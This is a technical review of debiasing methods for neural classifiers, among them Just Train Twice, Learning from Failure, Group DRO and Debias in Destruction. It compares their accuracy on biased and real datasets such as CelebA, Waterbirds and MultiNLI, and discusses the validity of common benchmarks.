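Under Kuang and colleagues' scoring, LMLP has no neutral samples, so low weights on neutral samples can't explain why the methods lose accuracy there. Low weights also can't fully explain the loss on unbiased data, where every sample is neutral and none can lose influence to another kind.

A broader version of the explanation fits both cases, in which all easy images, not just neutral ones, get less weight once the auxiliary model has learned the target. The similar results for LMLP and unbiased data on Colored MNIST also suggest this. Learning from Failure reached an average accuracy of 69.7% on LMLP data and 70.2% on unbiased data, while ordinary training reached 91.7% and 94.1%.

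The weights that Kuang and colleagues recorded for LMLP′ suggest that the auxiliary model does learn the target when the bias is weak. But the accuracy figures for weak bias come from LMLP rather than LMLP′, so the weights can't show how much of the accuracy loss is due to neutral samples.

Under LMLP, ordinary training on Corrupted CIFAR-10 was 80.4% accurate on aligned images and 62.5% on conflicting ones, a gap of 18 points. Learning from Failure reduced the gap to 4 points, but accuracy fell on both groups, to 59.1% on aligned images and 55.0% on conflicting ones. The model may have relied less on the type of image damage while also becoming worse at recognising the objects. On Colored MNIST, the method increased the gap from 7 points to 12.

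### How few examples make a network learn a spurious feature?

The ordinary networks in these experiments performed fairly well despite a bias in one colour out of ten. However, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* that a network can learn a rare spurious correlation from just one to three training images.

They took MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion, a set of small pictures of clothing, and chose a target class in each. They then added a fixed pattern to a few training images from that class and left all other images unchanged. The number of altered images ranged from none to 5,000 for MNIST and Fashion, and from none to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The seven patterns were of three types:

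- Three were small patterns, meant to test whether a network picks up a localised mark.
- Three were random noise across the whole image at different strengths, with the same noise in every altered image.
- One, used on images of zeros in MNIST, resembled the digit one.

To measure what a network had learned, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri added the pattern to test images and recorded how the prediction changed. Let f(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the target class for image x. The *spurious score* is the share of test images for which

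> f(x with the pattern) − f(x without the pattern) > ε

They set ε to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for these datasets. They trained five networks with different random seeds for each condition. They used a network trained on unaltered data as the baseline, because a pattern might change some predictions even in a network that was not trained on it.

For the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three altered images than with none in all six combinations of dataset and target class. Three images are 0.005% of the MNIST training set. In Kuang and colleagues' terms, the pattern has infinite magnitude, because it never occurs with another class, and a prevalence of 0.00005. By comparison, the linked colour under HMLP appears in 10% of the images.

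Noise across the whole image generally produced higher scores than the small patterns. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks prefer features that are easy to extract, such as those covering more pixels. Networks also learned the pattern that resembled a one, even though it overlapped with the area showing the digit. On CIFAR-10, they learned the patterns even though random shifts during training kept changing their position.

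The score counts any increase in probability above 0.1, so a high score doesn't mean the network changes its answer. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri therefore also measured accuracy, which hardly changed on ordinary test images but dropped significantly when they added the pattern to every test image. A standard test could miss the problem, because the spurious feature is so rare that the test set might not contain it.

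Such a correlation can also reveal private information. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri cite an earlier case of a face classifier trained on an image of Tony Blair with a pink background. The classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any image with a pink background, so an outsider could use other people's pictures to infer that the training set contained that image. In their own experiments, they found that an attacker could identify the altered images as training data more easily than the others.

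Methods that rely on an auxiliary model's errors get little useful information here. Every training image with the pattern belongs to the target class, so there are no images that conflict with the bias for the auxiliary model to single out. The paper points out that balancing the groups doesn't work either. Adding random noise to the inputs and penalising large network weights did reduce the effect, but limiting the size of each training update did not.

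The experiment used artificial patterns that were identical in every altered image. Natural features vary more, since two photographs rarely show the same skateboard from the same angle. A network may therefore need more examples to learn them. The result shows that rarity alone doesn't make a correlation harmless, but we can't infer from it how many photographs of men with skateboards would mislead a network.

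## Do debiasing methods fail on real datasets too?

On data that nobody had deliberately biased, Kuang and colleagues tested only one method without bias labels, Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that a first model got wrong. Compared with ordinary training, it raised worst-group accuracy on two of the three datasets and lowered it on the other.

### Just Train Twice on three datasets

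In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral, and ordinary networks do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word. In CivilComments, the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities form 16 overlapping groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy among them. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and accuracy is lowest for blond men.

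The table compares the preprint's results with those of Liu and colleagues, who introduced JTT. Group DRO uses bias labels in training, so both teams treat it as an upper bound.

| Dataset | Method | Worst group (preprint) | Average (preprint) | Worst group (JTT paper) | Average (JTT paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | ERM | 76.4% | 80.1% | 67.9% | 82.4% |
| | JTT | 73.0% | 80.5% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
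| | Group DRO | 78.7% | 82.1% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 50.9% | 92.1% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| | JTT | 59.5% | 91.3% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| | Group DRO | 80.2% | 83.9% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | ERM | 45.6% | 95.8% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| | JTT | 73.1% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| | Group DRO | 91.5% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

On MultiNLI, JTT scored almost the same in both papers. It beat ordinary training in one and fell below it in the other only because ordinary training scored 67.9% for Liu and colleagues and 76.4% for Kuang and colleagues. The second figure is unusually high, since Sagawa and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both reported 66.4%. Liu's and Kuang's teams both used BERT, a standard language network, so the choice of network doesn't explain the gap. The preprint gives no error bars for these datasets, and a fall of 3.4 points from such a high baseline is weak evidence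 that JTT fails on MultiNLI.

On CelebA, the two teams got similar results with ordinary training, but JTT did 8 points worse in the preprint. Two differences in set-up could matter. Kuang and colleagues trained the network from random starting parameters, while Liu and colleagues started from one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Liu and colleagues also tuned every method separately for each dataset, whereas Kuang and colleagues used default settings.

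The preprint's baselines can also be unusually low. In an extra test on Waterbirds, meant to copy the original set-up exactly, ordinary training reached 31.0% accuracy on the worst group and JTT reached 65.3%. Liu and colleagues had reported 72.6% and 86.7%. JTT therefore improved on ordinary training by 34 points in the preprint's test, compared with 14 in Liu and colleagues' results.

JTT improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but its average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 80.5%, or about 3,000 more errors on the 19,962 test images. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set (0.9% of images), there are only about 170 of them, and JTT classified roughly 50 more of them correctly. Someone who cares about equal treatment of blond men might accept that tradeoff, but worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show the added errors. Group DRO lost less than 4 points of average accuracy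 and did far better than JTT on the worst group.

### Balancing classes or removing a bias?

JTT's gains on CelebA and CivilComments may come largely from correcting unequal class sizes. As on Waterbirds, most of the first model's errors in Liu and colleagues' experiments came from the rarer class. Blond people make up only 15% of the CelebA training set. Blond women were 5.4 times as common among the errors as in the training set, so they made up about three quarters of the errors. They are bias-aligned, because most blond people in the dataset are women. Blond men made up only 9% of the errors.

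CivilComments is an even clearer case, since toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common among the first model's errors as in the training set, and this ratio was nearly the same for all eight identities. Non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common among the errors as in the training set. The first model misclassified 96.9% of toxic comments that mention Christians, the worst group. It had apparently labelled almost every comment non-toxic, so the second model trained with extra weight on nearly all toxic comments, whichever identity they mentioned. A developer could give toxic comments extra weight using the class labels alone. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes brings worst-group accuracy on CivilComments close to that of Group DRO.

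MultiNLI has three classes of similar size, so JTT can't gain from balancing them. Liu and colleagues still measured an improvement of 4.7 points, which suggests that class sizes don't explain all of JTT's gains. They also found that removing either the aligned or the conflicting examples from JTT's list of errors considerably lowered worst-group accuracy on both CelebA and Waterbirds.

The hair colour task also shows that a bias with a low magnitude can still be harmful. Its bias is weaker than those in the benchmarks. Calculated from the group sizes that Yang and colleagues list, its magnitude is about 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women, compared with 0.96 and 0.43 for the two backgrounds in Waterbirds. At a threshold of 0.1, only "man" is a biased feature, and the prevalence is a little over 40%. Yet in Liu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks are less accurate on blond men (47.2%)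 than on waterbirds on land (72.6%).

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Kuang and colleagues ran Learning from Failure and its relatives, four methods in all, on two benchmarks of real photographs, but not on these three datasets. All four beat ordinary training on BAR. On NICO, two did slightly worse than ordinary training, scoring 39.7% and 39.6% against its 42.6%.

SubpopBench, a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues, fills part of the gap. It covers twelve datasets, while an earlier comparison by Wiles and colleagues used four synthetic datasets and two real ones. Yang and colleagues describe all twelve as real-world, although Waterbirds is among them. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one that did best on validation data, and used it to train again with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

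The team also varied how much information the methods had. The table shows worst-group accuracy in the hardest case, where neither the training nor the validation data has bias labels. "Equal sampling" draws every class equally often. Classifier re-training (CRT) trains a whole network normally, then retrains only its final layer on balanced classes. The second column shows whether Yang and colleagues consider spurious correlation one of the dataset's problems.

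| Dataset and task | Spurious correlation? | ERM | Learning from Failure | JTT | Equal sampling | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | Yes | 69.1% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 76.3% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Yes | 57.6% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 74.1% | 69.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Yes | 82.1% | 72.3% | 82.6% | 81.0% | 83.1% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | Yes | 50.1% | 50.1% | 57.9% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
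| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | No | 41.7% | 13.7% | 60.4% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | No | 68.6% | 62.2% | 64.9% | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| MIMICNotes (mortality, from clinical notes) | No | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | No | 63.2% | 42.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | No | 66.4% | 57.3% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| NICO++ (photographs) | No | 35.0% | 28.8% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 33.3% |
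| ImageNetBG (photographs) | No | 76.8% | 70.1% | 77.0% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| Living17 (photographs) | No | 27.7% | 26.4% | 28.3% | 31.4% | 31.1% |
| Average | | 59.9% | 52.9% | 60.1% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

Learning from Failure beat ordinary training on Waterbirds, the standard benchmark, but did worse on most other datasets, nine in all, including all three that Kuang and colleagues used for JTT. This is the best independent support for their claim. Some of the differences are uncertain. On CelebA, the method's accuracy varied by about 4 points between runs, roughly the same as its gap from ordinary training. But on CivilComments, it scored 21 points below ordinary training and varied by about 7.

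JTT was on average no better than ordinary training. It did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments, where it had done better in the preprint. On MultiNLI it was 1.3 points lower, well within the variation between runs. A third method, CVaR DRO, also uses the model's errors to decide which examples to focus on, minimising the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. Its average was 57.8%.

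Methods that balanced the classes did better, even though they used no bias labels. CRT's average was 6 points above ordinary training, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which also retrains the final layer, reached 66.2%. Without one dataset, CheXpert, CRT's lead would be just under 4 points. The methods that did badly were mostly those that look for bias in a model's errors, so we can't conclude that training without bias labels always fails.

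Yang and colleagues examined why retraining the final layer works. They split each network into the layers that extract features and the final layer that turns those features into a label, and balanced the training of each part separately. On datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the feature layers lowered it by 0.3. The ordinary network had evidently already learned useful features of the target but given them too little weight.

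But balancing the final layer did not help where the main problem was rare attribute values. Neither change helped where the test set contained attribute values absent from training. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods had made progress on spurious correlation and unequal classes, but hardly any on these other two problems. By their classification, MultiNLI's only problem is rare attribute values, while CivilComments has both rare attribute values and unequal classes. Two of the preprint's three real datasets may therefore be poor tests of whether a method removes a spurious correlation.

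Yang and colleagues also found that higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. A model that flags more patients as ill will catch more of the ill patients in its worst group, but it may also flag many healthy ones, which they consider alarming for medical diagnosis.

### Choosing settings without bias labels

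JTT's results depend heavily on how developers choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy, JTT lost all of its advantage over ordinary training on CelebA, as it did on Waterbirds. The next table shows the worst-group accuracy they got on CelebA with each way of choosing the settings.

| Method | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
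|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |

All three figures in the last column are below the 47.2% that ordinary training reached when its settings were tuned for the worst group. Liu and colleagues note that choosing settings by average accuracy usually led to longer training and weaker regularisation, which let the networks fit the training data too closely.

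JTT is the same as ordinary training when the weight on misclassified examples is set to 1, so comparing the two on a large enough validation set with bias labels should show when a higher weight does harm. Developers without those labels can't make this check.

The preprint's use of default settings doesn't avoid the problem, because Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings with bias labels, separately for each dataset. They used a weight of 50 for CelebA and 6 for MultiNLI and CivilComments. If Kuang and colleagues reused those values, bias labels also helped produce JTT's scores in their table, although they list the method as having no bias supervision.

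In Learning from Failure, larger values of q push the auxiliary model harder toward the bias. Nam and colleagues used 0.7. Liu and colleagues tuned q on labelled validation data and chose 0.5 for Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.1 for MultiNLI and 0.00001 for CivilComments. At 0.00001, a sample whose correct label has a probability of 0.01 keeps more than 99.99% of its usual influence, so the loss is practically ordinary cross-entropy. The method therefore worked best on CivilComments with its main device for amplifying the bias effectively switched off, and even then it gained only 1.4 points over ordinary training.

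Yang and colleagues propose choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, a substitute that needs no bias labels. They compared this criterion with average accuracy on six datasets, using each to decide when to stop training. Worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below the best possible choice when they used worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when they used average accuracy. On CheXpert the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

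The criterion isn't enough for every method. Yang and colleagues used it to compare methods on twelve datasets, and JTT reached only 48.3% on CelebA, far below the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues had reported with labelled validation data. Worst-class accuracy falls when a model misses blond people in general, but blond men are such a small part of that class that a model can miss many of them with little effect on the score.

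### Methods that use bias labels

Group DRO beat ordinary training on the worst group in all three datasets, in both the preprint and the JTT paper. Its smallest lead was 2.3 points, on MultiNLI in the preprint, where the baseline was unusually high. On CivilComments, its average accuracy was lower than ordinary training's, by 8 points in the preprint and 4 in the JTT paper. These results don't support a claim that debiasing in general fails on real data, and Kuang and colleagues limit their claim to methods without bias labels.

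Even in principle, methods without labels can't always succeed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a paper about removing several such biases, cites a proof that two causal explanations can produce exactly the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. If every waterbird in a dataset appeared over water and every landbird over land, nothing in the images and class labels would show whether "waterbird" referred to the bird or the scene. A method without labels has to add an assumption, such as that networks learn the spurious feature first, and it can fail when that assumption is false.

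### Which benchmark should a developer trust?

Bell and colleagues examined whether common benchmarks can show which method is best. Bias labels were available in all their own experiments, so the disagreements they found between benchmarks aren't limited to methods that have to guess the bias. In results published by Yang and colleagues, methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and their scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR came first on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++. This can't be because all methods had reached the same ceiling on one of the two datasets, since the spread of scores was similar on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

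They propose three tests of a valid benchmark:

- *ERM failure*: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The last test requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic called K, which estimates how much harder a spurious correlation makes a task for a particular type of network. They train the same network twice, once with ERM and once with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Then they compare how well the two models predict the labels in the worst group of the test set:

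> K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ERM model) ]

A high K means that penalizing the model for using the spurious correlation makes it much better on the worst group, while a value near zero means the correlation isn't the main difficulty. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell in their test with noisy backgrounds. Using Group DRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values.

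The next table lists their results. The third and fourth columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column is Bell and colleagues' measure of how fast a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher value is better. Citybirds is their version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and AvP is their dataset of animals and plants from two continents.

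| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| AvP | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
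| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG failed all three tests, and MultiNLI and AvP failed the convergent validity test. Bell and colleagues don't blame MultiNLI's creators, who built it for a different purpose. MultiNLI's failure is less certain than it looks, because its K comes from a language network and most of the others come from an image network, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that such values aren't comparable. Still, a K of −0.15 fits Yang and colleagues' view that spurious correlation isn't the main problem in this dataset, so JTT's result on MultiNLI is weak evidence for or against debiasing.

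CelebA has the highest K of all, almost twice that of Waterbirds, although its bias magnitudes are much smaller. The two measures therefore rank these datasets in opposite orders. Unlike magnitude, K also depends on how easily a network can learn each attribute. For a developer who wants to know how much harm to expect from a bias, K is the more direct evidence. (Bell and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, because it treats gender as a binary that outside annotators judged from people's appearance.)

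### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues also tried using K to choose a method. For each of eight datasets, they found the benchmark with the closest K and applied the method that had done best on it. They compared this with always using Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with always sampling all groups equally, which had the best average over the valid ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

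| Dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
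| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

The closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. But its lead over the better of the other two rules was at most 1.1 points, and on MetaShift it trailed by 7.7 points. Averaged over the datasets, sampling the groups equally did slightly better than the more elaborate rule. Like bias magnitude, K requires bias labels.

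Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs of household objects from around the world, comes closest to a practical problem. Its groups are geographic regions, and earlier research had found that image recognition works significantly worse for regions outside the West. In Bell and colleagues' version, the model has to distinguish 42 kinds of object, and all three rules led to nearly the same accuracy in the worst region, about 59%.

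Its K was low, which suggests that spurious correlation isn't the main reason for the failure. A stove might look different in another region, for instance, and a network that had seen few such stoves could miss them without relying on any misleading clue. Debiasing would then be the wrong remedy, and more varied training data might help more. Poor accuracy for one group in real data therefore doesn't by itself show that a spurious correlation caused it, or that a debiasing method failed to remove one.

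### Several biases at once

All these scores concern biases that someone had labelled, but real data often contain unlabelled ones too. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes how making a model rely less on one spurious feature makes it rely more on another, an effect that Li and colleagues documented in 2023 and called "Whac-a-Mole".

Correcting for one spurious correlation can lead a network to rely on another. Suppose half of a collection's pictures show waterbirds, and that the background and a photographer's watermark each indicate the right kind of bird in 95% of the pictures, independently of each other. A network that uses only the background is 95% accurate. Adding the watermark doesn't improve this, because when two equally reliable clues disagree, each is right half the time. If a debiasing method then reweights the pictures so that the background no longer predicts the bird, a network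 that uses only the background will be right 50% of the time, and switching to the watermark would bring it back to 95%. If the watermark is easier to learn than the bird, the network will probably learn the watermark.

Bias labels for the background don't prevent this, so Group DRO is vulnerable too. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies the same weakness in how researchers usually evaluate these methods. The tests check whether a model avoids particular known biases, so a model can pass while relying on a bias nobody has tested for.

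The effect of adding a second bias can vary. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method against several biases at once, reports that the method's performance can change when a strong and a weak spurious feature occur together. One hypothesis is that the network then relies less on the strong feature, which would put its accuracy between the results for each feature alone. The paper leaves the effect of such combinations on ordinary training for future work. Kuang and colleagues' test distributions have only one spurious attribute each, so they can't show what happens when two occur together.

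## Can the methods be repaired?

Kuang and colleagues trace the failures on weak, rare and absent biases to an auxiliary model that learns the target as well as the bias. Their repair, *Debias in Destruction* (DiD), damages the target feature in that model's training images or sentences. DiD recovers much of the accuracy that existing methods lose on such data, but the repaired methods rarely outperform ordinary training with no debiasing.

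### How Debias in Destruction works

DiD is an addition to existing methods, and it changes only one part of them:

1. The developer chooses a transformation T that destroys the target feature and leaves as much as possible of everything else.
2. The auxiliary model trains on the transformed samples, with their correct labels.
3. The main model trains on the intact samples, with weights from the auxiliary model as before.

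The loss for the auxiliary model becomes

> loss = ℓ(M(T(x)), y)

where M is the auxiliary model, x is a sample, y is its label and ℓ is the loss that the original method already used, such as generalised cross-entropy in Learning from Failure.

For Colored MNIST, T cuts each image into square patches and shuffles them. This breaks up the digit but keeps the background colour, so the auxiliary model can learn little except which colours go with which digits. Neutral images, such as the blue three in the earlier example, should then keep a high weight.

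Other tasks need other transformations:

| Data | Target | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, BAR, NICO, Waterbirds | Digit, object, action, animal or bird | Shuffle patches of the image |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Convert the portrait to greyscale |
| MultiNLI, CivilComments | Meaning of a sentence or comment | Shuffle the words |

Shuffling the words of "the dog chased the cat" hides which animal chased the other, but a word such as "not" stays recognisable in any position. Shuffling therefore suits MultiNLI, where negation words are the spurious feature. It suits CivilComments less well, because insults also stay recognisable and are often what makes a comment toxic. Greyscale is also imperfect for CelebA, since blond hair still looks lighter than black hair.

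### Results on weak, rare and absent biases

Kuang and colleagues present their main results as gains over the unrepaired methods, and the gains are large. Across the rare-bias (HMLP) and weak-bias (LMLP) versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, DiD added an average of 16.6 points to Learning from Failure and 11.7 to DisEnt.

The next table compares the repaired methods with ordinary training by accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, or by average accuracy where the training data was unbiased.

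| Training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure + DiD | DisEnt + DiD | Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble + DiD | DisEnt with BiasEnsemble + DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: HMHP | 48.5% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| MNIST: HMLP | 85.2% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| MNIST: LMLP | 91.1% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| MNIST: unbiased | 94.1% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 89.1% |
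| CIFAR: HMHP | 29.4% | 37.1% | 39.1% | 32.9% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR: HMLP | 55.9% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 50.2% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR: LMLP | 62.5% | 62.0% | 60.8% | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR: unbiased | 67.9% | 57.3% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 63.0% |

Outside the severely biased HMHP settings, the repaired methods beat ordinary training only on Colored MNIST under HMLP, by a clear 3 to 5 points. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, every repaired method scored below ordinary training under both HMLP and LMLP, although some of the gaps were no larger than the variation between runs. On unbiased CIFAR images, the repaired version of Learning from Failure was still more than 10 points worse than ordinary training.

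Even on Colored MNIST, where the repair succeeds, accuracy falls on some images. Under HMLP, average accuracy on the balanced test set was 89.8% for ordinary training and 89.1% for the best repaired method, because the gain on conflicting images came with small losses on the far more numerous neutral ones. Accuracy on aligned images, the red sixes, was 99.3% with ordinary training and 83.0% with the repaired Learning from Failure. For DisEnt with BiasEnsemble, DiD lowered accuracy on these images from 41.8% to 32.0%, probably because a purer auxiliary model gives them even less weight.

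Kuang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 to shuffling that only partly destroys the features of the object. A handwritten digit is only a shape, but a frog or a lorry also has a texture and colours that survive shuffling. This explanation fits the figures and suggests that DiD will work less well on ordinary photographs than on digits. Kuang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains with BiasEnsemble to its overlap with DiD.

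DiD did better on NICO, the benchmark of animals in different surroundings. All four repaired methods scored between 52% and 56%, compared with 42.6% for ordinary training. Two of them had scored below ordinary training before the repair. On Waterbirds, three of the four remained slightly below ordinary training.

### Results on real datasets

For real data, Kuang and colleagues combined DiD with Just Train Twice (JTT). The table shows worst-group accuracy. It also includes their separate Waterbirds test with a larger network and the scores Liu and colleagues had reported for JTT without repair.

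| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | JTT + DiD | Group DRO | JTT in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% | 69.3% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% | 81.1% |
| Waterbirds | 31.0% | 65.3% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 86.7% |

DiD improved JTT on all four datasets. JTT had already beaten ordinary training on three of them, and DiD widened the margin. On MultiNLI, where JTT had done worse than ordinary training, DiD closed most of the gap.

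The last column makes those gains harder to interpret. JTT with DiD did worse on CivilComments and Waterbirds than Liu and colleagues reported for JTT alone, and almost the same on CelebA. Liu and colleagues used bias labels to tune JTT separately for each dataset, so DiD may be compensating for poor settings as much as for a flaw in the method. Testing this would require adding DiD to a well-tuned JTT.

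Average accuracy on CelebA also rose from 80.5% to 86.9%. Ordinary training reached 95.8%, so the repaired method still made about 1,800 more errors on the test set.

Kuang and colleagues also tried DiD on the related problem of identifying the bias. B2T, an existing method, collects the images that an auxiliary model gets wrong and looks for words that describe them. For blond people in CelebA, it should find the word "actor", which stands for men. With DiD, the score for "actor" rose from 0.125 to 0.188, and accuracy on the subgroup the word picks out fell from 86.7% to 85.3%, so the word pointed to a slightly harder subgroup. Both changes are small but in the right direction.

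### How much depends on the transformation?

How well the repair works depends on how the developer destroys the target. Kuang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with Learning from Failure on the HMLP version of Corrupted CIFAR-10.

| Change to the auxiliary model's images | Size in pixels | Conflicting images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 54.2% |
| Shuffle single pixels | 1 | 51.4% | 55.4% |
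| Shuffle patches | 2 | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| Shuffle patches | 4 | 49.4% | 55.4% |
| Shuffle patches | 8 | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Shuffle patches | 16 | 49.7% | 53.7% |
| Cover the centre | 8 | 45.2% | 51.6% |
| Cover the centre | 16 | 47.3% | 50.9% |
| Cover the centre | 24 | 49.0% | 52.6% |
| Cover the centre | 32 | 52.4% | 55.8% |

A patch size of 8 raised average accuracy by 8.9 points, while sizes of 2, 4 and 16 changed it by about one point or less. The preprint doesn't explain why 8 works so much better than both 4 and 16, which is surprising. The sensitivity test lists a margin of error of 0.8 points for the average at size 8, but the main results list 2.6 for the same average. The smaller margin is probably a copying error, because it exactly matches one from the Colored MNIST experiment. The 8.9-point gain is well outside either margin.

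The last row is odd in another way. A 32-pixel square would hide a 32 × 32 image completely, leaving the auxiliary model no bias to learn. It would have the same loss on every image, about 2.3, and the weighting formula would then favour images that the main model already gets right, the opposite of what debiasing intends. Yet accuracy on conflicting images rose by 4.7 points, two thirds of the gain from the best patch size. If the square really covered everything, much of that gain came from switching off a harmful auxiliary model and not from capturing the bias better. (Elsewhere in the preprint, the image size for this dataset is 224 × 224, in which case the square would cover only the middle.)

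A developer can identify the right patch size here by comparing accuracy on a balanced test set, but balancing a test set requires bias labels.

### What the developer has to know

Kuang and colleagues argue that DiD is practical because developers usually know the target feature and need no information about the bias. That is reasonable for digits. In medical images, it can be much harder to identify the visual features that indicate a disease, let alone remove them all, and small signs of illness could remain inside a patch.

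The transformation also has to preserve the bias, which is difficult to guarantee when nobody has identified it. Shuffling preserves background colour and image noise, so the test datasets suit the method. But shuffling, at least with small patches, could make a skateboard unrecognisable, because people and networks recognise it largely by its shape. The skateboard is Kuang and colleagues' example of a strong but rare bias in real photographs. Converting images to greyscale would likewise remove any bias that consists of a colour.

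DiD thus replaces bias labels with the weaker assumption that the target and the bias differ in a way the developer can exploit. Several newer methods look for the bias in other ways.

### Ranking samples by how spurious they are

*SEBRA* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks the samples within each class by *spuriosity*, the degree to which they contain spurious cues, instead of dividing them into aligned and conflicting samples.

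Sebra ranks samples by the order in which a network learns them. Samples with more spurious cues tend to be easier to learn, but ordinary training departs from this pattern as it goes on. Sebra therefore steers training so that the network keeps learning samples in order of decreasing spuriosity. The ranking then guides *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to represent some pairs of samples similarly and other pairs differently.

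Kappiyath and colleagues report better results than earlier methods without bias labels on several standard benchmarks, including CelebA, BAR and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object in the scene are correlated with the type of car. None of the three benchmarks was designed to test a weak, rare or absent bias.

Ranking samples could suit rare biases better than dividing them into two groups, since neutral samples might fall in the middle. But samples also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to bias. In a class with no bias, the method would still produce a ranking, which might only order samples from neat to untidy handwriting.

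### Turning a model's mistakes into bias labels

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, build an auxiliary model in stages and use its predictions as bias labels:

1. Train a network on a random tenth of the data.
2. Apply it to the whole training set, and in each class keep the half of the samples on which it is most confident.
3. Train a new network on those samples only, which should be mostly bias-aligned.
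4. Repeat the selection and retraining, three times in total by default.

The method uses the last network's prediction for each sample as that sample's bias label. If the network classifies a waterbird as a landbird, the method treats the picture as containing something typical of landbirds, such as a land background.

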